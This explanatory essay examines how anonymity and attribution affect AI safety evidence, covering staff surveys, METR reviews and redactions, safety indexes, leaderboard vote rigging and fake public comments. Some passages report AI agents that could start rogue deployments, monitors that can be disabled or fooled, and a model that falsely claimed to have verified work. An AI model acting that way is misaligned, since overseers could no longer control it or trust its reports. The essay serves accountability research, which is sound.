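In the published results, alarm among staff appears to rise from zero to 28%. In the original answers, it fell slightly, from 31% to 28%, a difference that isn't meaningful in groups this small. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that it suspected the numbers would fall if it talked to respondents, as they had last time. It therefore used the result of an earlier, one-sided follow-up to discount new answers that it hadn't followed up. It did not say whether the forms carried names.

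The survey also mattered less by then, because Anthropic had rewritten its policy. A model would meet the new threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Staff views on entry-level researchers were now only indirect evidence of whether a model met the threshold.

Anthropic followed up on other staff opinions in a similarly one-sided way. In the first weeks of internal use, some people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims caused some selection bias, since nobody looked for contributions that staff had overlooked.

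For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic relied on its earlier finding that Mythos Preview, a more capable model, fell short. It assessed Claude Mythos 5 afresh in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Fable 5, its version for general use, includes no staff survey in its assessment of research automation. It instead gives examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of these, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case it told an employee that it had verified a reporting tool "end-to-end", but the tool failed as soon as the employee ran it.

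Evidence like this depends much less on who is willing to speak up, because readers can judge the model's mistakes for themselves. But Anthropic chose the examples to show where the model fell short of human researchers. It also said the main reason for its conclusion was that staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. That judgment still depends on people's impressions, and readers can no longer see how many employees disagreed.

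The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has separate headings for the model's shortcomings, a test called CoBench, and "cross-cutting metrics" of how much AI speeds up research. It has no heading for a staff survey, though such metrics can include employees' estimates.

### The disputed fourfold gain

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely and averaged about four times. A footnote in METR's later survey describes this as a poll of 130 people on Slack. Anthropic's system card doesn't specify whether colleagues could see each other's answers. In *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), The Next Web reported the figure as the median estimate of 130 research staff.

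Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company can tell what the number means. Taken literally, it could mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast. The post doubts this and roughly guesses 1.55 times instead.

The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress. Redwood's model treats progress in research as a product of labour and computing power. If staff work L times as fast with the same computers, research speeds up by about L^0.55. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall pace is:

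pace = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

A fourfold productivity gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a 1.55-fold gain would make it about 1.2 times as fast. The exponent relating productivity to the pace of progress is uncertain, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, a true fourfold gain would more than double the pace and cross Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one its staff reported, while Redwood's main estimate is that a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people spent answering it, and whether the company believed the result.

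A large reported gain can come from work of little value. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of their working week and AI doesn't speed up the rest, the academic works 3.9 times as fast overall (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But without AI, they might never have thought the website worth building.

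METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate the speed of their work from its value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical. Seven people reported gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

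METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected for the overconfidence METR had found in its earlier experiment, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do work that gains less from AI. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were closer to the truth. But they were answering a survey from their employer, which was known for a sceptical result on the subject, so some may have given the answer they thought a careful colleague would give. Anthropic's employees could feel pressure to give higher estimates when asked how useful their company's product is.

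METR and Redwood disagree somewhat about whom a company should ask. METR recommends managers or people who study productivity, because it hopes their answers will be less biased. Redwood is most interested in employees who understand exactly what the question means, even if they are an unrepresentative group. It would also prefer an outside organisation to run the survey, so that staff don't have to give their views directly to their employer.

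### A survey from outside the companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, runs one such survey, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks whether they know of concerns someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, and what happens when they do. Employees can answer these questions from experience, so anonymity should reduce accuracy less here than in a forecast of what a model will do.

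AIWI promises not to record IP addresses or use cookies, and it advises respondents to use a personal device and a private network. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer. AIWI also tells respondents it won't rank companies, which gives them less reason to make their employer look good or bad.

An anonymous online survey open to anyone could attract pranksters, journalists or a company's publicity staff, so AIWI has to check that respondents are insiders. It recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is replying, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. AIWI may mean only that it doesn't collect data that identifies a device, but an employee worried about being identified could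 reasonably want it to say so explicitly.

Each check involves a compromise. If AIWI sends a separate link to each group it recruits, it learns something about whoever uses each link. Former employees could pass the trivia test, and without cookies or internet addresses it is hard to stop one person from answering more than once. A safer arrangement would split the work between two organisations. One would confirm that a person works at an AI company and give them a random code from a shuffled batch. The other would run the survey and accept each code once. If the first kept no record of who got which code, the two organisations could not link names to answers even by pooling their records.

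AIWI has promised a report on its survey, but the survey page gives no results, so they can't yet be compared with what staff have told their employers. Some employees seem to want anonymity. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns without giving their names, 16 of them about AI safety. The total is higher than the number of named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade, though AIWI may have searched more thoroughly in the recent period.

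Employees have some reason to be cautious. According to The Information, OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, a policy it dropped after a public outcry in 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company after campaigning for better whistleblowing policies.

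### Anonymous channels that the law requires

Some laws require companies to let staff report problems anonymously. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to do this for accounting concerns. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to let employees who work on managing the most serious risks anonymously report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the act. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and tell its directors about reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, still lists the act among the rules the company follows. The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to keep a reporter's identity confidential, but lets each member state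 decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

To send the monthly updates, a company needs a way to write back to someone it can't name, such as a mailbox that the person opens with a code. The company can also use the mailbox to ask questions, which it can't do with an anonymous survey form. But the channel covers only employees with certain safety duties, and it is of little use to someone who is merely worried. A researcher who sees a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold may not have a specific danger to report, but could record that doubt in a survey that offered more than one answer below 50%.

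## Red-team reports and evaluator panels

Outside testers aren't employed by the company whose model they test, so they should find it easier than employees to report bad news. But they usually need the company's permission to see anything the public can't, and they will need it again for the next model. To judge how far to trust them, readers need to know who they are, who pays them, and whether the company could change or block what they wrote.

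### Bylines and vetoes

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't name the chemists who scored the model, so readers can't look up where they work or whether they own shares in an AI company. Company authors have sometimes been easier to identify. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists two internal reviewers and four authors, including Holden Karnofsky. SE Gyges points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Karnofsky used to run a foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, that funded the organisation METR grew out of. METR wrote the independent review of the sabotage report. The connection doesn't show that METR went easy on Anthropic, but it would have been much harder to spot if the report hadn't named its authors.

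METR publishes some of its work under individuals' names and some under only its own. It promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it can't remove. But when an evaluation carries only METR's name, readers don't know which of the 27 technical staff listed on its website did the work, so they can't check the evaluators' ties for themselves.

METR has also become more open about its terms. In June 2026, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 without mentioning payment or whether Anthropic could change the text. In September, METR (2026) began its summary on Mythos 5.1 with a note on independence, explaining that the work was unpaid, that METR wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final wording for the system card.

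Other METR reports had different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) each cover one company.

| Document | Byline | What the company could do to the text |
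|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 evaluation, June 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September 2026 | METR | Review and edit it, with METR approving the result |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but not block the report |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes | Veto it or redact any part. Anthropic did neither |
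| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | METR | Redact non-public information. Anthropic did so heavily |

A right to edit doesn't always change much. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR researcher, listed what METR had removed before publication: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions or tone, and that a company review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. Readers have to trust Sato that the conclusions and tone were unaffected, but the claim does have a named source.

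METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept free use of their models. SE Gyges objects that model use is the main thing these companies sell, so a large free supply is worth a lot of money. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

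These are good reasons to ask how independent METR can be, but they concern its incentives. In practice, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once, including the staff survey on Opus 4.6. SE Gyges suggests that METR could hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. Readers would learn more from such a review than from a list of names, because few outsiders can find out who is friends with whom.

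### Four companies in one report

The *Frontier Risk Report* is the clearest case of anonymity for organisations. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered the month from 16 February 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before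 publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments but did not need their approval to publish, which some earlier arrangements had required.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5, by contrast, relied on tests through the ordinary programming interface and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR couldn't use those tests to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and said a more confident assessment would need more time and more information from the company.

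The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved, perhaps partly because they could keep their names off them.

The tradeoff is that readers can't always tell whose safeguard failed. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and someone could disable or fool them. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

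Anonymity of this kind also spreads suspicion. If a report describes a failure at one of four companies without saying which, a reader with no other information gives each a 25% chance of being responsible, so three-quarters of the suspicion falls on companies that did nothing wrong. Naming can also be unfair, because a company that lets a tester in can look worse than if it had refused. For example, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring, in a collaboration that an Anthropic employee had started, and METR published the weaknesses and named Anthropic.

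As another protection, any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information. A list of four participants therefore can't show whether a fifth company started and then left. Suppose a third of the companies that begin such an exercise have alarming evidence, and half of those leave. Only a fifth of the remaining companies will have alarming evidence, so the industry will look safer than it is.

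METR itself writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that it depends on good relations with the companies. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it objected to a redaction only if the matter was fairly important. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it calls a subjective judgment. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant to the main question. METR still stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the summary wrote that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

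METR shares details of an unreleased model only with the researchers directly involved, so fewer of their colleagues can notice a mistake or question a lenient judgment.

Whether the bargain was worthwhile depends on the reader. A legislator deciding whether internal AI agents need regulation can use an industry-wide finding without knowing which company did what, but the finding is much less useful to an insurer, a customer or a regulator responsible for one company. METR says that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

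### Evidence that only the reviewers saw

The October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment shows how much hidden evidence can matter. Jurkovic and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's models, as of July, might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers never intended. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

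The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company left out of the public one. Their review said these examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have cut this statement or vetoed the whole review, but did neither. The public therefore learned how the unpublished examples had affected the reviewers' assessment, without seeing the examples.

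A company can mislead readers this way without intending to. Attackers learn more from incidents a monitor missed than from those it caught, so a company that withholds dangerous details will tend to withhold more misses than catches. Suppose a monitor catches 12 incidents out of 20. If the company withholds four of the eight misses and only two of the catches, the public sees ten catches and four misses. The monitor appears to catch 71% of incidents, when it actually caught 60%.

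An outsider who has seen the full material can correct for this by saying whether the missing parts would change a reader's mind. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it read text withheld from the public and judged the redactions against four criteria. For later work, published in November 2026, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

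METR was trying to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The companion review also shows that a public summary can omit doubts expressed in the private version. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main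 indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgment, "much more than would be ideal" according to METR. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Reporting that the team wasn't unanimous helps readers even without the dissenters' names.

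Anthropic had a named person to answer for the redactions, so critics know whom to question, whether or not his explanation is convincing. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote in a public post, which Brinsa cites from the Associated Press, that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and he defended them as commercially sensitive.

Three weeks before METR published its November assessment, Anthropic had announced wider access for evaluators. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. The company also wrote that evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.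 METR will learn more with better access, but the public will benefit only to the extent that METR can share what it learns.

### Seven named judges with private grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2026 relies on public evidence but hides which reviewer gave which grade. Its seven named reviewers include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

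The Institute assigns each reviewer to some of the Index's six areas according to their expertise, and reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The Institute then averages the grades in each area, and averages the six areas to get a company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

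Readers can't trace a published grade to a reviewer, but other reviewers sometimes could. If only two people graded an area and the Institute published an exact average, each could work out the other's grade. The Institute publishes a letter grade for each area, which makes this harder because several averages share the same letter.

Averages also hide disagreement. If all seven reviewers give a company a C, its average is 2.0, but it gets the same average from three As, three Fs and one C. In the first case the company has a mediocre safety record, while in the second it may have done something that experts interpret in opposite ways. The Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each area without naming the reviewers, although in a panel this small, readers might easily guess who gave an outlying grade.

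Reviewers can explain their grades in writing, and the Index quotes some of their remarks without names. One set of remarks called the companies' attempts to prepare for existential risks "entirely inadequate". A company can dispute that, but it can't ask the reviewer what would have been adequate. Attributing the quotations might make reviewers write more carefully, or more gently, as named reviewers did in some of the journal trials.

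The Index protects companies much less than the *Frontier Risk Report* does. The Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies a questionnaire and published which ones replied. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The Institute notes that this was xAI's first failure to respond. Replying also counts towards a company's grade. A company can't leave silently, but the Institute can't verify what companies tell it and mostly has to assume that their official documents are truthful. METR, by contrast, let companies withdraw and saw their internal models.

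In the questionnaire, the Institute also asks companies about the independence of their outside evaluators. For this edition, it added questions about financial ties, governance ties and whether an evaluator depends on the company for much of its business. This makes the company responsible for disclosure, since it knows whom it has paid, and can reveal a conflict of interest even when the evaluator's report is unsigned.

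### Rankings by anonymous vote

The Institute chose which companies to grade partly from the leaderboard of Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names. Hiding the names until then stops people from picking a model because its brand is famous. Voters are also anonymous, which makes it easy to take part, and the site has collected millions of votes.

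The site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, turns votes into ratings with a formula similar to the one chess players use. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the estimated chance that a voter prefers A is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A lead of ten points means voters prefer the leader only about 51.4% of the time, so a few false votes can matter. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 contests against models with the same rating. If someone adds 100 false wins, its win rate rises to 51.6% and its rating rises by about 11 points.

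To rig a voting-based leaderboard, an attacker first has to work out which unnamed answer came from the model they want to promote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could do this more than 95% of the time. They also found, in an offline simulation, that roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking if the leaderboard had no defences.

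An attacker may need even fewer votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) notes that, with more than 190 models on the site, only about 1% of contests would involve the attacker's chosen model. But every rating depends on the others, so an attacker can also help that model by voting strategically in contests between other models. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, the researchers improved a model's rank by adding only hundreds of new votes.

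Careless voters can also distort the ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that a model could move by up to five places if 10% of votes were of poor quality. This fits the worry that people take less care when they can't be held accountable for their answers, though these voters also have almost nothing at stake.

The site's operators took the risk of manipulation seriously and helped write the study by Huang and colleagues. They already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote and looked for suspicious users, and they were adding logins and more tests to check that visitors were human. The thousand-vote estimate therefore applies to a site without these defences and doesn't show that anyone has rigged the real one. A login also makes a voter pseudonymous, so the site can discount an account that always favours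 the same company, but one person can still open several accounts.

AI companies can also exploit the site's anonymity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions under temporary names and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about ten points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it was. The site's operators disputed several of the paper's claims and replied that any developer could submit models for testing. Equal access would treat the companies fairly, but luck would still inflate the best score, and a company with more models to test can make more attempts.

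### Protecting people who report flaws

Giving a name is riskier for someone who reports breaking a model's safeguards than for someone who votes on a website, because the person reporting may be admitting to a breach of the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' rules against misuse also deter honest researchers, who fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

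The researchers asked AI companies for two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would agree not to suspend their accounts for this testing. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher probing a safeguard looks much like a criminal trying to get past it. The researchers suggested that companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for testers in advance, or offer a fair way to appeal against a suspension. Vouching would assure the company that someone responsible had checked the tester, without the company having to choose every tester itself.

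Longpre and many of the same researchers extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for sending reports to every developer affected. The shared system matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

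These proposals would make it safer to report under one's own name, which suits different people than anonymous reporting does. University researchers build careers on published findings and want the credit, so an anonymous form is of little use to them. Someone whose employer has a contract with the AI company may have more to fear from losing the contract than from a lawsuit, and a promise not to sue wouldn't protect the contract. California's SB 53 doesn't help outside researchers much, since its anonymous reporting channel is for certain employees.

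A safe harbour also depends on the company's own view of good faith, so a researcher who publishes something embarrassing may not be protected. An outside body that rules on disputed cases would make the promise more credible.

### When a name is necessary

An AI company can often check a report of a flaw without knowing who wrote it. If someone reports that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard, the company can try the prompt. The reporter needs to be reachable for questions, but a pseudonymous account is enough for that. They need to prove who they are only to collect a reward or claim legal protection.

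It is much harder to check a report that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and a skilled tester would find it 80% of the time. If that tester finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17%:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. If a careless tester who would find the flaw only 20% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 44%. It would fall further if a careful tester found nothing, but both testers may write the same sentence in a system card. Someone whose reputation will suffer if the model later fails should therefore sign the conclusion that it is safe enough and say how hard the testers tried. The company official who decides what to redact should also sign that decision, because outsiders can't judge a decision about evidence they haven't seen.

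Red-teamers don't all need to give their names publicly. The organiser can confirm their qualifications, ask about shares and contracts, and publish a short description beside each score. For example, "Has worked with toxic chemicals for over ten years" would help readers interpret the 0 that the chemist gave Mythos 5.1. The description has to stay general, since colleagues could identify someone from a detailed one.

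Publishing panellists' names but keeping their individual grades private is a reasonable compromise, provided that somebody without a stake in the results can see who gave which grade. Readers can check the panel for conflicts of interest, and a company can't punish a reviewer for a particular F. The operator of a mass vote needs to know only that each account belongs to a different person and hasn't voted suspiciously.

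Readers can sometimes hold an organisation accountable for a report without knowing who wrote it. METR, for example, has a record that readers can examine, and it would suffer if it approved a dangerous model. But readers can't tell from its name whether individual evaluators have conflicts of interest, such as friendships, former jobs or hopes of future ones. If METR wants to sign a report only as an organisation, it could have an outside auditor check the people who worked on it for such conflicts and publish the findings.

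## Public comment on AI rules

A regulator that asks the public about a proposed rule has to accept comments from strangers, whereas an institute that recruits an expert panel can check who its members are. If the regulator receives millions of comments, they may come from millions of people or from one person using millions of false names.

### How a comment reaches a rule

US federal agencies propose about 3,700 rules a year, mostly through a procedure called *notice and comment*:

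1. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
2. Anyone may comment before a deadline, usually on Regulations.gov or the agency's own website.
3. Staff sort the comments, read them and post them in the docket, though agencies differ in how they post duplicates.
4. The agency publishes a final rule and explains how it dealt with the significant points. Someone who thinks it ignored one can ask a court to strike the rule down.

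The law on public comment doesn't require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to check who they are. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, covered ten agencies that receive a lot of comments. GAO later noted that all ten accept anonymous comments in practice. Even when a form requires a name, it accepts any character in that field, according to Federal Times' *How government lags in the who's who of public comments* (2019). But the websites may record a visitor's internet address or browser type, so a comment without a name isn't always strictly anonymous.

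An agency can adopt a rule that nearly every commenter opposes, provided that it has considered their arguments and has good reasons. When GAO asked agency staff what mattered to them, an office at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rated the substance of a comment "extremely important" and the totals for and against a rule "slightly important" (regreport.info, *GAO report*, 2020). This is only one office's answer, and it still gives the totals some weight.

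An anonymous commenter can change a rule by pointing out a flaw that staff can confirm in the draft. As ACUS points out, an unnamed writer's claim of first-hand knowledge carries much less weight, although it may prompt staff to ask a company for its records. Staff also have no reason to believe an unnamed writer who says that thousands of engineers agree, unless they can count the engineers.

### Four kinds of comment that people confuse

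| Kind | What defines it | What an agency may misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | The writer gives no name | How much the writer knows |
| Mass campaign | Many people send similar text at a group's request | How many people care, and how much |
| Computer-generated | Software wrote some or all of the text | How many people took the trouble to write |
| Falsely attributed | Someone used a real person's name without consent | Whose opinion it is |

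A comment can belong to several of these categories at once, but most combinations are harmless. For example, a retired engineer might ask a chatbot to tidy up a letter and then sign it. The comment would count as computer-generated, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, gave a similar example of a newcomer who uses AI to help draft a comment.

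Mass campaigns are the most disputed form of public comment. Some people who took part in ACUS's work on the subject wanted agencies to discourage them, because rulemaking isn't a referendum and identical letters add work without adding information. Others replied that agencies can learn from the letters about public values and how willingly people would comply with a rule, as The Regulatory Review recounts. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* objects to treating genuine letters like fraudulent ones. That seems right, because ten thousand people who each agree to send the same letter are still ten thousand people, even if the letters may make only one argument.

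### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some websites' traffic over others'. It received almost 22 million comments by the deadline and another three million afterwards. About 6% were unique. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla et al., 2022) reports that more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second on nine occasions.

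New York's Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Contractors for the broadband industry, which supported the repeal, had submitted more than 8.5 million of them, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Another 9.3 million came in under false identities, and one college student who opposed the repeal was responsible for more than seven million of those. Neither side could therefore fairly claim that the docket showed public opinion.

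The fraud was enormous, but its effect on the FCC's decision is much less clear, because the agency didn't have to count the comments. Writing before the release of ChatGPT, Balla and colleagues concluded that mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments were not a crisis "at this time", and they knew of no evidence that such comments had done widespread harm to particular rules.

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), GAO looked for false attribution more widely by surveying people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies. Depending on the agency, 5% to 30% said they had not made the comment. MeriTalk reports that 48% to 87% confirmed theirs. At the agency with the lowest confirmation rate, at least 22% must have neither confirmed nor denied making the comment. Some people may have forgotten a form they filled in years earlier, so a denial doesn't prove that someone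 stole their name. The survey also left out comments without an email address, which were the majority at eight of the agencies.

Investigators could spot much of the net neutrality fraud because it was crude. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, showed that a language model could write more convincing fakes. He had software write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submit them to a federal website. They made up just over half of all the comments on the proposal, and he then withdrew them. People he asked to tell the machine's comments from human ones did no better than chance.

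Weiss generated his comments with a model that is primitive by today's standards, so an agency can't expect its staff to recognise machine-written comments by reading them. He didn't test whether his comments would have changed the officials' decision.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have shifted sales from gas heaters to electric ones, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a firm that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the firm but did not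 tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

This case is a standard example of AI fraud, but people often overstate the evidence. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 people about their emails and only five replied. Three knew nothing about the emails and two confirmed sending them. The agency said this was too few to draw a conclusion. A coalition of local governments, however, told state legislators that "many" people had disowned their emails when the agency checked.

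Those five probably weren't a random sample. Someone who discovers a forgery has more reason to reply than someone who clicked a button and forgot about it, but a person whose real name was paired with a false address would never have received the agency's question. Even if the sample were random, the share of emails sent without permission could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The agency would need about 100 replies to estimate the share to within ten percentage points, and that estimate could still be biased. At the same response rate, getting that many replies would mean contacting about 3,300 people.

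Staff found other warning signs. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. Several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address, though a firm that sends messages for willing people might also use one address. CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign and told a trade magazine that the firm had contacted more than half a million people. If so, only about one in 25 would have had to agree to send an email, so the number of emails alone isn't evidence of forgery.

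It is also hard to tell how much the emails affected the vote. Insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides. But according to Klink, almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. South Coast AQMD's public list, *Comment Letters*, includes letters from heater manufacturers, cities and environmental groups, and roughly 850 opposing letters filed in batches. Most of the 20,000 emails don't seem to be on it, so outsiders can't use the list to examine them.

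The evidence of forgery is better in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering similar rules. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent the opposing comments that carried their names. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. The regulator's staff had noted the local opposition and recommended a year's delay.

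Green also found that Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the quarter when the Council campaigned against the rules. The Council did not say what the money was for. The payment came to light through lobbying disclosures, and checking every letter-writer's identity would not have revealed it. A regulator judging a mass campaign may learn more from knowing who funded it than from knowing who signed the letters.

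### Who comments on AI policy

Consultations on AI have been much smaller. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received just over 10,000 submissions. This was a request for information, not a proposed rule, so the government had no duty to answer the points raised. It is unclear from the total how many different people wrote or how many withheld their names.

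OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all responded under their own names. The plan, published in July 2025, included measures AI companies had asked for, such as faster permits for data centres and support for exporting American AI. But the administration already favoured both, so the overlap is weak evidence that the companies' submissions changed the text.

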